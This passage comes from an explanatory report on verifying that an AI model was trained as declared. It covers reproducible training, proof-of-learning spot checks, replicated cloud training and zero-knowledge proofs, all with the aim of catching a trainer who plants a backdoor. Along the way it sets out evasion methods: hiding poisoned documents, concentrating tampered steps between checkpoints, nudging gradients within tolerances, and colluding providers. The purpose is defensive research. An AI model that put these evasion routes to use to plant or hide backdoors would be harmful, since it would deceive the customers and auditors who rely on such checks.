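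Attackers have since used doctored compilers in practice, without the self-copying step. In 2015 someone distributed an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, through Chinese file-sharing sites. Without knowing it, developers who used this copy put malicious code into their iPhone apps, including the messaging service WeChat.

Training software passes through several compilers, including those that produce instructions for graphics chips. A compromised compiler could change the starting weights, swap the examples in a batch or alter an update, even if the recipe and source code were clean. If the bank repeated the training with the same compiler, it would get the same backdoored model and conclude that the company had been honest. So a complete recipe has to name the exact compilers and libraries, and the bank needs some reason to trust them.

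David A. Wheeler described a good test for ordinary software in 2005. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been doctored, this second result should match it bit for bit. A doctored compiler would pass only if the attacker had also doctored the unrelated compiler in a compatible way.

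The bank could apply the same idea to training by repeating the run with software from a different supplier. But even two compilers free of backdoors may arrange the same additions in a different order, and computers round after each addition, so the resulting weights will differ slightly. The bank then has to decide how large a difference rounding can explain.

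## Repeating a training run exactly

If a second run gave exactly the same weights as the first, the bank could compare hashes of the two models instead of deciding how large a difference to accept. Some software projects already check ordinary programs this way. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, defines a reproducible build as one in which anyone who starts from the same declared source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. The developers of the free operating systems Debian, Tails and NixOS have put a lot of work into reproducible builds to guard against a compromised build server, the machine that turns source code into the program people download. Anyone can compile the published source on their own machine and compare hashes, so an attacker would have to tamper with all of those machines in the same way to avoid detection.

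A training run is harder to repeat. Hatta's list of what determines a trained model includes the data, code and settings, but also the type of graphics processor (GPU), its driver and the wiring between machines. The hardware matters because computers round numbers as they calculate.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. The result depends on where it starts:

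(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 → 1.00 + 0.004 → 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) → 1.00 + 0.008 → 1.01

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.3828125. The smaller total lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so when the computer rounds to 16 bits, the larger total becomes 23.390625 and the smaller becomes 23.375. Rounding makes the gap between them about 8,000 times larger.

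Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among many parallel threads and may add their partial results in whatever order they finish, which can change from one run to the next on the same chip. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a set of repeated runs with the same seed in which the losses agreed for two updates and diverged at the third.

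Software settings can fix the order on one type of GPU. Other types divide the work differently because they have different numbers of computing units and amounts of fast memory. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a deterministic run, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, from a reproducible one, which also gives it on other hardware. They list further obstacles to reproducibility. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. The same random seed can also produce different numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of GPU produced identical random numbers from one seed only when asked for up to 40,960 at a time. When they asked for one more, the oldest chip gave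 different ones.

The resulting models are usually close together. In Srivastava and colleagues' measurements, changing the GPU type moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. But a hash changes completely if a single bit changes, so it cannot show whether a difference is small. A verifier could compare the weights directly and accept small differences, as some schemes for replaying samples do, but a dishonest trainer could cheat within that margin.

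### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by having the trainer keep a log. In their scheme a client pays a trainer for a model, and an auditor with different GPUs repeats the run:

1. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic, although the client wants 32-bit weights. Differences between GPUs then appear first in the extra digits.
2. After each layer's computation, the trainer rounds the results to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences.
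3. Rounding fails when a result lies near the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may land just above the midpoint and another just below. For such values the trainer logs whether it rounded up or down. For all others it logs "ignore".
4. The auditor repeats the run and, wherever the log gives a direction, rounds the same way as the trainer.
5. Both parties hash the weights at agreed intervals and put the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints.

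The "ignore" entries prevent a different mistake. Suppose the trainer's result is just below a 32-bit number and the auditor's is just above it. Both should round to that number, but an auditor told to round up would get the next 32-bit number instead.

Srivastava and colleagues tried this on two small models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on 50,000 pictures, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly in every pairing across three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti). Rounding and logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor.

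Storage is a bigger obstacle. After compression, the log took up about 96 megabytes per update for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. Each GPT-2 update covered only 512 tokens, so the log took up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 5.9 trillion tokens, like that of Olmo 3, would need about 230 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. Almost all of the log goes unused, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per update. Srivastava and colleagues hope that someone will find a way to predict which entries will be needed.

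A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. When the auditor's own result is close to a midpoint, the auditor follows the log, so the trainer can choose between two slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings and there are few corrections per update. But 25 corrections per update add up to about two million choices over the whole ResNet-50 run. Each has a tiny effect, but nobody, including Srivastava and colleagues, has shown how much a trainer could achieve by choosing them all deliberately.

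### Finding the first disputed checkpoint

If the roots differ, the auditor still has to convince others that the trainer is at fault. Suppose the run has 1,024 checkpoints, and the trainer mixed doctored loan applications into the data just after checkpoint 700. Checkpoint 701 is the first on which the auditor and trainer disagree. They find it by repeatedly comparing their hashes for the first half of the checkpoints still in question. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first.

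| Comparison | Checkpoints covered | Result | Still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | match | 701–704 |
| 9 | 701–702 | differ | 701–702 |
| 10 | 701 | differ | 701 |

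Ten comparisons are enough because 2^10 = 1,024. Both parties accept checkpoint 700, so a judge can start there, repeat the updates up to checkpoint 701, and see whose hash is right. That takes about a thousandth of the full run's computation. The same procedure exposes an auditor who makes a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work further. After finding the disputed update, the search continues within it until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The trainers also don't have to save every checkpoint. If they save 20 and recompute intermediate ones only where they disagree, they repeat less than 6% of the run.

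Verde is designed for a client who gives the same job to several trainers. The client gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If they are all dishonest, perhaps because they secretly have the same owner, the client will accept a wrong one.

### Fixing the order of addition

Arun and colleagues object that rounding logs work only if the differences between GPUs stay within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. Their software library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, a GPU multiplying two matrices can compute the entries of the result in parallel, but it has to add the products within each entry one after another. The first version of RepOps handled only one GPU at a time.

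In September 2026 Donaghy and colleagues, at the same company, Gensyn, extended the method to a cluster. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs for 27.8 days. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 updates on an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a standard processor, and should get the published hash. To make this possible, Donaghy and colleagues had to fix more than the arithmetic within each chip:

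- The order of the data depends only on the seed and the dataset, not on how many GPUs share the work.
- The random number at each position is computed directly from the seed and the position, so it doesn't matter which chip computes it.
- The GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed order, which a single machine can imitate by doing each GPU's share of the work in turn.

Replaying the run on different hardware can also help detect a doctored compiler. Code for Apple and NVIDIA GPUs passes through different compilers, so if only NVIDIA's were compromised, the Apple replay would give a different hash. The bank can therefore apply Wheeler's test to training without allowing for rounding differences. It would still have to trust RepOps, which is proprietary and used in both replays.

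An update in the main part of the run took 48 GPUs 28 seconds, which is about 22 minutes of work for one GPU. Repeating the whole run on one H100 would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different updates and together cover the run. A buyer who relies on the volunteers' reports has to believe that they are independent of the trainer and that together they have checked every update.

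Most developers who make training deterministic do so to find bugs. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit by bit to trace faults in large-scale training, including hardware glitches that silently corrupt a calculation. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is becoming standard in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic software for every stage from pretraining to use, with "minimal performance overhead". Reinforcement learning usually uses one program to generate the model's answers and another to train on them, and their arithmetic can differ. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to make the two match exactly.

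### What exact repetition costs

The cost depends mainly on whether the verifier can use the same kind of hardware as the trainer.

| Work | Model and hardware | Where the result is identical | Training time compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 7 billion weights, eight H100s | Same hardware and settings | 1.016 to 1.082 times |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 and 117 million weights | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
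| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion weights, one A100 | Different GPUs | 1.67 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights, 48 H100s | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, standard processors | About 5 times |

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the lowest overheads in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, with 1.6% when the model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of the overhead came from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones.

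In that test, each GPU computed whole layers. The largest models often need tensor parallelism, which splits the computation of each layer among several GPUs that then add up their partial results. NVIDIA's fastest method for doing this isn't deterministic for large amounts of data. The deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tried cut the speed of this exchange by 64% or 89%. They estimate that the faster setting could lengthen each update by 6 to 10%, or by much less if the GPUs can compute and communicate at the same time, but they haven't tested this on a full run. They also think custom software could remove most of the slowdown.

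Going further made training so slow that Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2. Computing a hash of the full training state added another six seconds to every update.

The verifier then has to pay for a second run. The bank can afford this easily, since an ordinary computer can train a classifier on a million short forms. Training the larger Olmo 3 model for 47 days on 1,024 GPUs would cost about $2.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. Published estimates of the cost of training Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, range from $60 million to $120 million. For a model of that size, making the run deterministic might cost a few million dollars, but repeating it would double the training cost.

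### What the developer has to disclose

Anyone who repeats the run needs the entire recipe, including every training document, and ends up with a copy of the finished model. A company that sells access to its models would therefore have to hand over its most valuable secrets. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that if a trainer fine-tunes a secret model for its clients, only auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights can check the work. This gives the trainer a say in who audits it. Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to avoid the disclosure altogether.

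The law can also prevent others from repeating a run. As Hatta explains, developers often aren't allowed to share their training data, because it contains personal information or copyrighted works, or because the legal exception that let them collect it doesn't cover redistribution. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI therefore requires only enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That may satisfy a researcher, but it doesn't help the bank, because *h* and *h′* are also equivalent by the usual tests.

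Publishing the whole training recipe reveals the data filters that Banerjee and Aarne want kept secret, which can make it easier to poison the next model if it uses the same filters. Disclosing the recipe only to a few auditors is safer in this respect, but then everyone else has to trust the auditors.

### What a match proves

If the bank repeats the run and gets exactly the weights the company delivered, premises 3 and 4 hold for the declared recipe. The company could not have put doctored applications into the last batches or added a signature checker afterwards, because either would have changed the hash. The match also supports premise 2, because the bank could not have reproduced the weights if the company had left out something that affected them. The exception is something the bank's own machines also supplied, such as a compromised compiler that both parties used.

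A match doesn't test premise 1, because rerunning a poisoned recipe reproduces its backdoor bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues are right that their audit can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data, but they go too far when they add that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, about 80% of the tokens come from the web, and Donaghy and colleagues relied mostly on other people's filtering. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, every volunteer would still confirm the published hashes, and nobody would notice the poison. A pattern planted in the starting weights would go unnoticed in the same way if the recipe simply lists those weights.

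A mismatch doesn't prove fraud either. A bug, a hardware glitch of the kind Zhou and colleagues look for, or an unrecorded restart would also change the hash. Once investigators find the first disputed update, they can examine it for the cause. A single corrupted number suggests a faulty chip, while a batch with different data needs an explanation.

### Which models an outsider could rebuild

Open-1B is the first language model that outsiders can rebuild exactly on hardware of their choice. Donaghy and colleagues have published its data, code, hashes and a checkpoint for every 100 updates.

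The developers of Olmo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia have also released their data and training recipes. With enough computing power, an outsider could use any of these releases to train a very similar model, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that the weights would differ slightly. Smaller omissions can also make a run harder to repeat. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes an attempt to repeat the pretraining of DataDecide, a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints came without the training settings, so the researchers had to reconstruct those settings from the institute's old scripts. They could at least compare the starting weights before training.

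DeepSeek, by contrast, has deterministic training software and publishes its models' weights, but not the full training data and recipe. It may therefore be able to repeat its own runs exactly, but outsiders cannot.

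## Proof-of-learning and spot checks of a training run

Repeating a whole training run doubles the computing cost, so the verifier of a large model may want to replay only part of the run. This spot check needs a starting point and a result to compare against. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer supply both by keeping a log during training. Later spot-check schemes use parts of this protocol or are designed to fix its flaws.

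### What the trainer logs and the verifier replays

As the run proceeds, one update or step at a time, the trainer logs:

- a checkpoint of the weights at regular intervals, such as every thousand steps;
- which examples went into the batch at each step, and a hash of those examples;
- the settings at each step, such as the learning rate.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes or timestamps it. If the data are confidential, the trainer can publish only their hashes and later show the verifier the examples that a replay requires. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

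1. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares the numbers in each layer with the declared distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. For each pass through the data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the few intervals with the largest moves.
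3. The verifier replays the selected intervals, starting from the trainer's checkpoint and using the logged data and settings.
4. The verifier accepts an interval if the distance between the replayed weights *W′* and the trainer's next checkpoint *W* is at most a threshold δ.

The test of the starting weights is sensitive to training. In one of Jia and colleagues' classifiers, the weights looked different from fresh ones after a single step, and in another after about seven. But the test wouldn't catch random numbers like those Goldwasser and colleagues designed.

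The verifier needs a threshold because hardware rounds differently from one run to the next. The threshold has to be larger than the largest difference between an honest run and its replay, but smaller than the distance between two models that different people trained independently. Jia and colleagues measured these distances on two small image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps. When they replayed one entire run with the same starting weights and batches, the result was 95.5% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. That gap is far larger than the one Srivastava and colleagues found between types of GPU, so the noise depends heavily on the run. After a single step, the difference was only 0.1% of the distance between independent models. The verifier therefore restarts from the trainer's checkpoints, so that less noise builds up.

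For classifiers this small, the log takes up little extra space, because trainers often save a checkpoint after each pass anyway. But at four bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model takes up 28 gigabytes. Saving one every thousand steps would require about 40 terabytes, and saving one every step would require about 40 petabytes. The verifier would also need the optimiser's state to resume training.

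Spot checks can also reveal nearly all of the training data to the verifier when training makes many passes over it. If the verifier replays 5% of the steps in each of 200 passes, the chance that it sees a given example at least once is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%. For a language model trained on its text only once, the same check would reveal about 5% of the text.

### Why a backdoor is harder to exclude than theft

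Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could prove ownership by producing the log, which a thief who copied only the weights would not have. And a developer who splits training across many outside machines could check that each had done its share. In both cases, the protocol is meant to show that somebody did the training. It succeeds if forging a log takes at least as much work as training the model honestly.

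That standard makes sense for a thief, who gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a new model. But a company that mixes doctored loan applications into the training data does all the work of training and a little more, so the standard doesn't rule it out. Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard for verifying data, under which the check has to hold against anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, including someone willing to spend more than the original run cost.

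The rule for choosing intervals is also designed to catch forgeries. An invented checkpoint tends to be an unusually large jump from the one before it, so it makes sense to check the largest moves first. But a few doctored applications among thousands of genuine ones might not produce a large move, and the verifier may never replay the interval that contains them. Like a full replay, spot checks can support premise 3, that the run was faithful, but not premise 1.

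### Forgeries that fit inside the tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued that a forger would save no computation by working backwards from the final weights, because undoing a training step takes at least as much computation as performing it. They did not prove that every forgery requires a lot of computation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a way around the argument in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forger has the final weights and the dataset, invents the checkpoints, and makes small changes to the training examples until a replay from one checkpoint lands within δ of the next. This is easiest if neighbouring checkpoints are less than δ apart, because the altered examples then only have to keep the weights almost unchanged. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the forgery took less computation than honest training.

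Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) reported in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only if the verifier allowed long intervals and a loose threshold. The group, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, also found forgeries that need less computation. In one, the forger declares a learning rate so small that a replay hardly moves the weights. If the fabricated checkpoints are also close together, the difference stays below δ whatever the data are. This forgery requires no training and passed even when the verifier replayed every interval. Another exploits the rule about large moves. The forger performs a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to find and fabricates the rest.

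The tolerance allows such forgeries because it limits the size of a difference, whatever its cause. If the threshold is too low, honest trainers fail because of rounding. A threshold high enough for the noisiest honest step is too loose for less noisy ones. Fang and colleagues proved that a tightest suitable threshold exists for each step, but nobody knows how to calculate it. A threshold that shrinks with the size of the update stopped every forgery known at the time. They still concluded that proving the protocol secure would require a better understanding of how training works.

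Someone planting a backdoor can use the same tolerance to change what the model does. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using 100 inputs for each on which the model only just preferred the right answer to the runner-up. At each training step, the dishonest trainer added a term to the gradient that favoured the runner-up, making it as large as the distance threshold allowed. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

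| Steps between checkpoints | BERT (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals save storage, but more noise builds up in them, so the verifier has to allow a larger difference. On two of the three models, a trainer could change all the answers Su and colleagues had chosen and still pass the distance check at every interval. However, they deliberately chose answers that were easy to change, and changing one answer achieves less than planting a trigger that works on any input.

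Exact replay closes this gap. If the trainer uses software like that behind Open-1B, the verifier can set δ to zero and compare hashes. Any addition to the gradient, however small, would then cause a mismatch in any interval the verifier replayed.

### The chance of catching tampered steps

Suppose that replay is exact, and the verifier picks a fraction *f* of the steps at random. The trainer has tampered with *k* steps. The verifier misses any particular one of them with probability 1 − *f*, and misses all of them with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

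1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Catching one is enough, because a single step that doesn't match disproves the transcript.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 tampered step | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula for finding a trigger by random tests has the same form, but there the planter can make the chance that each test finds the trigger as small as they like. In a spot check, the planter can minimize the chance of detection by tampering with only one step, but that chance is still *f*, which the verifier chooses.

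For spot checks to work, the trainer must commit to every checkpoint before learning which steps the verifier will replay. Otherwise, it could tamper only with steps that won't be replayed. The verifier must also choose the steps unpredictably, which rules out any fixed rule, such as replaying the steps that change the weights most.

In practice, the verifier can start replaying only from a checkpoint, so it has to check whole intervals between checkpoints rather than single steps. This helps someone planting a backdoor if they concentrate the tampering. If there is a checkpoint every thousand steps and all 300 tampered steps lie between two neighbouring checkpoints, a verifier who replays 1% of the intervals has a 1% chance of finding them, compared with 95% if it could check 1% of the steps individually.

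In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, and by a rough count they contained fewer than 300,000 tokens in total. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 4 million tokens per step, so all 250 would fit into one batch. If a trainer scattered them undeclared through the whole run, nearly every one would fall in a different step, and replaying 1% of the steps would expose the trainer about 92% of the time. If the trainer put them all into one step, the chance would be 1%, though the backdoor might not take hold in a single step.

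In training runs of 10,000 steps, Su and colleagues tampered with 100 steps for each of ten chosen inputs and changed the model's answer to all ten. The image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's barely changed, so a customer who looked only at the test scores would not have noticed the tampering.

Later training can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker has reason to plant it near the end of the run, and a verifier has reason to replay late steps at a higher rate. Fine-tuning usually takes a small share of the total computation, so the verifier might replay all of it and only sample steps from the much longer pretraining. The attacker would then have to plant the backdoor earlier, and it would have to survive more honest training.

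Many independent checkers can share the work of checking a run, as Donaghy and colleagues hope volunteers will do for Open-1B. If each volunteer picks one of the 80,957 updates at random, some updates will be replayed several times and others not at all. Giving any particular update a 95% chance of being replayed takes about 243,000 replays, three times the number of updates. Volunteers working through a shared list would need only 80,957 replays, but then one dishonest volunteer could take the tampered update and report that it matched.

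### Testing what the model remembers

Replaying a step is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to every interval. It relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For a document *d*, they define

memorisation of *d* = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

A high value means the model predicts *d* better than comparable text from outside the training data. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every thousand steps. On average, memorisation of the data from each interval peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded.

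This lets the verifier test whether a checkpoint came from the declared data. If the trainer invented the checkpoint by blending two others, the peak is missing. If the trainer spliced two runs together, the later checkpoints show no trace of the earlier data. The test could also reveal that the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the data in an interval. Examining 1% of the documents is enough, and the tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training, plus whatever is needed to replay suspicious intervals.

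The method is weakest at detecting undeclared additions to the training data. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers a document without having the document, but may notice that the weights moved further than usual, which is a reason to replay that interval. Choi and colleagues detected a 5% addition this way when the extra data were computer code and the declared data were web text. But 5% of one of their intervals is about 25 million tokens, more than 80 times the size of 250 poisoned documents. An addition of only 250 documents can escape notice, so the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. A trainer could also make the weights move less by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

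The same scheme derives its seeds from hashes, which stops a forger from designing examples after seeing the weights to push them in a chosen direction. Zhang and colleagues' attack requires this step, but someone hiding a few extra documents doesn't need it.

In Su and colleagues' experiment with the language model, the dishonest trainer changed 86 of the 100 chosen answers, both with the memorisation test and with no check. The trainer had used all the declared data to train the model, so there was no missing data for the test to detect.

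### Giving the same work to several cloud providers

A customer who lacks the computing power to replay training can ask other companies to do it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide a training job into short stretches. One cloud provider runs the whole job. For randomly chosen stretches, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and settings to several other providers and compares the models they return.

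Honest providers' models differ a little because of random choices and hardware noise. To keep these differences from hiding a backdoor, the customer compares the models' behaviour instead of their weights. The customer covers parts of a test image in many different ways and records how each model's predictions change. Models from honest providers form a tight cluster, and the customer suspects any provider whose model lies outside it. The customer doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

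Jia, Wyllie and colleagues tested this in 15 experiments, each with 16 simulated providers. Half of the providers were honest, and the others each planted a different backdoor. The method caught all 120 malicious providers, including some that used attacks designed to be hard to detect, and wrongly accused one honest provider. It therefore classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%, which the abstract mistakenly describes as the share of malicious providers caught. Most of the models were small image classifiers. The method also classified all five providers correctly in a test with a text classifier.

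Those results apply to stretches that the customer replicated. If a provider needs to tamper with only one step, the chance of catching it is

(number of replicated stretches × steps per stretch) / total steps

which is simply *f* again. Suppose the customer divides the job into 45 stretches and sends five of them to six additional providers. A single tampered stretch has an 11% chance of being among those five. The extra work is 30 stretches, or two-thirds of the original job. The customer can't save much by using fewer providers, because the statistical test needs about six honest ones to work reliably.

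A check also can't detect tampering that happened before the replicated stretch of training. In some of the experiments, the model already contained a backdoor when that stretch began. Honest providers continued training from those weights, and the method correctly did not flag them. A customer who replicated only that stretch would have had no evidence of the earlier tampering.

The method assumes that dishonest providers don't work together and don't use the same backdoor. That is plausible for rival companies acting on their own, but less so if one intelligence service has agents at several of them. Providers that returned the same backdoored model would look close to each other, and if there were enough of them, the tight cluster could be the dishonest one.

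Jia, Wyllie and colleagues also let attackers train their backdoored models to imitate honest ones, and none succeeded against the recommended comparison. Su and colleagues had more success with small changes to the gradient. They adapted the method to a language model, with one dishonest provider and six honest ones, and changed 64 of the 100 chosen answers while the dishonest provider's model still clustered with the honest ones. This is not a fair test of the original method, which works only for classifiers, and Su and colleagues were comparing their adaptation with their own scheme. The result does suggest that comparing behaviour on sample inputs can miss a change that affects only a few other inputs, as a backdoor does.

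### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues' own scheme, OVIG, also uses a tolerance but measures a different quantity. It is meant for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune an existing model.

1. Before the job starts, somebody runs a short piece of the training honestly on several kinds of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. These differences, multiplied by a safety factor of three in the tests, become the tolerance.
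2. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint at the end of each interval and commits to all of them on a blockchain.
3. A random draw selects some of the intervals, and a committee replays them.
4. For each selected interval, the committee computes the gradient at the replayed weights and at the provider's checkpoint, using the same batch of data. It rejects the interval if the two gradients differ by more than the tolerance.

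The committee uses gradients because some training methods cap or rescale each update, which can shrink the visible effect of tampering on the weights. It also looks at the whole spread of differences, from the smallest to the largest, rather than a single distance, because a large change to a few numbers can disappear in a total over millions.

Su and colleagues tried four kinds of cheating on language, image and text models: skipping part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision than promised, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every tampered interval. It also stopped the attack that makes small pushes to the gradient. The strongest pushes within the tolerance were far too weak, and the attack changed none of the 100 chosen answers on any of the three models, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. Honest providers failed on at most 1.1% of intervals,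 a rate reached when the committee used a tolerance measured on a different dataset.

These results are for intervals that the committee opened. A million-step run in which the committee opens 25 of the 500 intervals reportedly takes 14.3% more computation than unverified training. A provider who tampers with one interval therefore has a 95% chance that the committee won't open it. Opening 15% of the intervals raises the extra computation to 42.4%, and the chance is still 85%.

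The tests also involved rather light training, with Su and colleagues adjusting only about 25 million of the language model's 4 billion weights when they measured overhead. They exclude attacks that tamper with the optimiser's stored averages. A provider could use those averages to influence later steps, so a verifier would need to check them separately. The tolerance comes from experiments, so a new kind of model or chip may need a new tolerance.

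*Training Witnesses* (2026) makes the record denser by having the trainer save a sketch, or short summary, of the weights at every step. This lengthened the training of a model with 2 billion weights by up to 19%. If the trainer commits to these sketches, it can't later change its account of any step. But a sketch made after a tampered step accurately summarizes the tampered weights, so somebody still has to recompute that step to discover the tampering.

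### Penalties in place of certainty

If a verifier can't afford to catch every cheat, a large enough penalty might discourage them from trying. OVIG requires the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if any opened interval fails. Su and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be for honesty to pay better than cheating:

penalty > (costs saved + (1 − *p*) × *V*) / (*p* − *e*) − fee

Here *p* is the chance of catching the cheat, *e* is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, *V* is the private value of a successful deviation, and the fee is what the customer pays for the job.

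In their example, a deposit of about $493 is enough when 5% of the intervals are opened. That figure depends on what the cheat stands to gain. With *p* = 5% and *e* = 0.5%, the penalty has to be about 21 times *V*, ignoring the costs saved and the fee. If a backdoor in the bank's loan classifier were worth $1 million to the company, the company would have to deposit about $21 million. Few suppliers could do that, and those that could would probably charge the bank for it. Opening half the intervals would reduce the required penalty to about $1 million, but the committee would have to replay half the run.

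These methods are not worth the effort for the bank's small classifier. Spot checks are meant for models as expensive to train as Llama 3.1. Replaying 1% of such a run would cost around $1 million and would probably expose a trainer who had tampered with hundreds of scattered intervals. But a 95% chance of catching a single tampered interval would require replaying 95% of the run.

A deposit also deters only someone who would lose it. Su and colleagues assume that providers want to maximize profit. An employee who tampers with a run for a foreign government has other motives, and the employer would lose the deposit.

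## Cryptographic proofs of training

A spot check can miss a single tampered interval, and it reveals some of the trainer's data and weights to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof of training could in principle avoid both drawbacks. The trainer supplies a cryptographic proof that a given recipe produced the weights, and the verifier checks it without seeing the data or the weights. The bank could then be sure that the company had followed its recipe at every step.

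### What the proof establishes

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined proofs of training. The trainer, or prover, publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights. It then proves that it knows a dataset and weights that match the commitments, and that running the agreed algorithm on the dataset gives those weights.

Such a proof needs three properties, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, define roughly as follows:

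- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover with a feasible amount of computing power can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, an efficient program that knows only the public statement could produce a record of the exchange that no efficient test can tell from a real one. Since that program never had the secrets, the real record can't give them away.

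The bank relies on soundness and the company on zero knowledge. Many proofs are also succinct, meaning short and quick to check. A proof can be succinct without hiding anything, though people in the blockchain industry often call any succinct proof "ZK", as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### One training step as equations

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how this works for a simple network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

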